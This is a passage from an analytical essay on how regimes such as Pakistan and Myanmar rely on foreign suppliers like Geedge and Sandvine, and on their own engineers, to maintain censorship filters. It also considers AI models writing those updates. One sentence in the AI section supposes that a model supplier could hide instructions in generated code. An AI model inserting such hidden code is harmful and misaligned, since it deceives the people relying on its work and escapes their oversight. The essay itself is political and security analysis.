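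The machines thus stayed while the code and the people responsible for it changed. Sandvine's departure seems to have given Pakistan little reason to censor less, because another company was ready to take the contract and could use the existing machines. Global Voices reports that the replacement system was also better at monitoring local traffic and detecting circumvention tools.

If reports that Netsweeper supplied the filter Pakistan installed in 2013 are right, Geedge was at least the country's third foreign supplier in about ten years. Pakistan probably had to pay each time, but it did not have to rebuild its own engineering staff. Nobody has published tests of how well the old filter worked between Sandvine's exit and Geedge's arrival, so we can't tell from this case how long Pakistan could have managed without updates.

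### Who gains the leverage

When a regime buys a filter, some of the leverage its own engineers would have had over the running system passes to the supplier. The supplier may even be able to create a need for its services when no opponent has adapted. Global Voices reports that Geedge used a licensing tool from the French company Thales to put time limits on clients' access to its software. Amnesty International says Geedge's machines and software won't operate without the tool. Thales replied that Geedge's software does not rely on it. Both could be true if the software could run without the tool but Geedge had set it to stop when a licence expired.

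How tightly Geedge can control its clients is uncertain. The documents describe the software licences in Myanmar as "long-term". Justice For Myanmar thinks the network linking the filter's control centres there is probably isolated from the internet. If so, Geedge's staff in China could not connect to it whenever they liked, although InterSecLab found that the company's systems rely on remote management. Tong and Cai caution that the leak contains little about prices and contract terms.

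The Chinese government may gain leverage too, since Geedge works closely with a state laboratory. Tong and Cai found no explicit government orders in the files. Still, a junta that relies on Geedge for monthly updates has a reason to avoid a serious quarrel with Beijing. Geedge also depends on suppliers. The Tom's Hardware article *China's Great Firewall springs huge leak* says that early systems reportedly ran on HP and Dell servers, and that Geedge turned to Chinese hardware in response to sanctions.

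None of this helps the people living under the filter much. An engineer in Yangon might refuse to block a messaging app because her friends use it to avoid arrest, but an engineer in China has less at stake and may never learn what happened to the app's users. Foreign companies can have other reasons to stop, as Sandvine did after public criticism. Such pressure works best on companies that want customers in democracies, and Geedge seems to have less to lose, judging by its clients so far.

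Local workers keep some leverage because somebody has to operate the equipment. Pakistan's telecommunications regulator runs the country's filter, and in Myanmar the system is installed in 26 data centres belonging to 13 companies. Technicians could delay repairs or disconnect cables. But a government can replace them more easily than it can replace Geedge, and their sabotage would be easier to spot than a developer's deliberately bad code.

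A regime can outsource engineering more easily for repression than for war with a peer. Two visiting engineers may be enough for a censorship filter whose software changes slowly, whereas an army under fire may need a fix within days. Long update intervals therefore make it easier for a regime to rely on a supplier's engineers, though it still needs engineers. A supplier may also be unwilling to help a regime fight another of its customers.

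### If AI writes the updates

AI systems that write software could reduce the need for engineers without handing their work to a foreign company's staff. A demanding test of such a system is whether a program's maintainers would accept the changes it writes. Suppose they would accept about half.

That figure wouldn't apply directly to a police system. A maintainer may reject code that works but would be hard to maintain, and a ministry could let the model try several times. But a ministry that had dismissed all its engineers would have no maintainer to reject bad changes.

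As long as AI makes mistakes, the number of updates matters. Suppose a model writes every update, half of them are unacceptable, and nobody checks. An army that updates monthly would install six bad updates a year, while a police system that needs one update in ten years would get a bad one about every 20 years. The regime could therefore trust AI with its police systems sooner than with its weapons. If only 1% of updates were bad, the army would install a bad one about every eight years, and the difference in update frequency would matter much less. With a nearly perfect model, the regime could dismiss most of its military and police programmers at about the same time.

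How well a ministry can check the model's work depends on the job. A program can test a filter automatically by trying to open banned sites, much as researchers do from abroad. Testing whether a surveillance system finds secret dissidents is harder, because the ministry doesn't have a list of the ones it missed. War often gives faster, clearer feedback, since an army can see whether its shells hit. Some military updates might therefore be easier for the model to get right than domestic ones, even though the army needs updates more often.

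Opponents can use AI as well. Volunteers who write circumvention tools could ask a model for a new way to disguise traffic whenever a filter blocks the old one, which would raise the adaptation rate. The filter might then need new code every week even as the ministry employed fewer programmers.

Some work would remain, because even with new code the military would still have to build interceptors and train their pilots. A filter needs less new hardware, so automation might take over all of the domestic engineers' work first. That would preserve part of the gap between repression and war, but the gap would have little to do with how clever the opponents are.

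The regime would also depend on whoever supplied the model. A company that provides AI over the internet can close an account or train its models to refuse certain work. SpaceX has already restricted satellite service for a chosen group of users. The supplier might also be able to hide instructions in the code its model writes, and a ministry without engineers would have little chance of finding them. If the ministry used the same model for its police and its army, the supplier could stop updates to both.

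A regime could reduce this risk by running an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on its own computers, so that nobody could withdraw it. But it would still need people to run those computers. The model writing the ministry's updates would also gradually fall behind newer ones that the regime's opponents could use, and the ministry would eventually need people who could replace the model.

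### One staff for the army and the police

A regime that fears its neighbours will keep military engineers anyway, and it can send them to repair police systems when necessary. Iran's security services could use much the same expertise to interfere with GPS during the January 2026 protests and in the war that followed. Such a state might spend almost nothing extra to keep people who could update a domestic system, even if it left a filter unchanged for years.

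These engineers could gain power at home because the regime needs them for war with other states. Suppose 200 of them maintain the army's drones and refuse to adapt the drones for use against protesters. The ruler cannot dismiss them without weakening his army.

Rulers have long faced this choice with soldiers, which the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge examined in *The Dictator's Army* (2015). Rulers who fear a coup often promote officers for loyalty, restrict training, keep decisions in a few hands and discourage officers from sharing information with one another. These measures make a coup harder to organise but also weaken the army in battle. Talmadge argues that rulers choose according to the threats they face. In the Iran–Iraq War, Saddam Hussein relaxed some of these controls after serious setbacks in 1986, and the units that benefited fought much better in 1988.

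Applied to engineers, her argument suggests that a ruler would tolerate competent, independent-minded specialists as long as he feared a foreign army more than he feared them. If the foreign threat faded, he might promote loyalists and forbid teams to share code. A domestic system that rarely needed updates could keep working for years under these conditions, while a weapon that needed monthly changes would soon suffer. Rare updates would therefore lower the quality of the engineering staff before they reduced its size.

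In *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens argues that rulers face a related trade-off in organizing their security services. Rulers who mainly fear coups divide these services into competing agencies and recruit from narrow, trusted groups. Such agencies watch one another, but are worse at learning what the population is doing and tend to use more violence. Rulers who mainly fear popular unrest do better with a unified service that recruits widely. Her main cases were Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines.

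A single engineering staff resembles the unified service. Its members can use the same skills everywhere, so a programmer who has solved a jamming problem for the army can pass the solution to the police. But they can also all stop work together. If the ruler splits them into rival teams, one team can replace another, but each knows less and may hide how it works. Greitens's findings suggest that this could also endanger the population, since a regime with poor information may turn to crude and violent methods.

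Neither Greitens nor Talmadge was writing about programmers, and the comparison between officers and engineers has limits. Officers command people with guns, but engineers who stop work may only leave a system without updates. An automated army would make engineers more like officers, because the people who could change its software might be able to change whom it obeys. The ruler would then have to protect himself from a coup by his engineers as well as a strike.

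Long update intervals help a ruler most when he divides his engineers between the police and the army. He may not find 200 skilled engineers willing to work against protesters, but a police system that rarely changes might need only five. He could pay those five well and leave the others to the army. But each of the five would be harder to replace, and they could fall behind if an uprising required several updates in a month. The ruler would then have to turn to the army's engineers, including those who had already refused to work against protesters.
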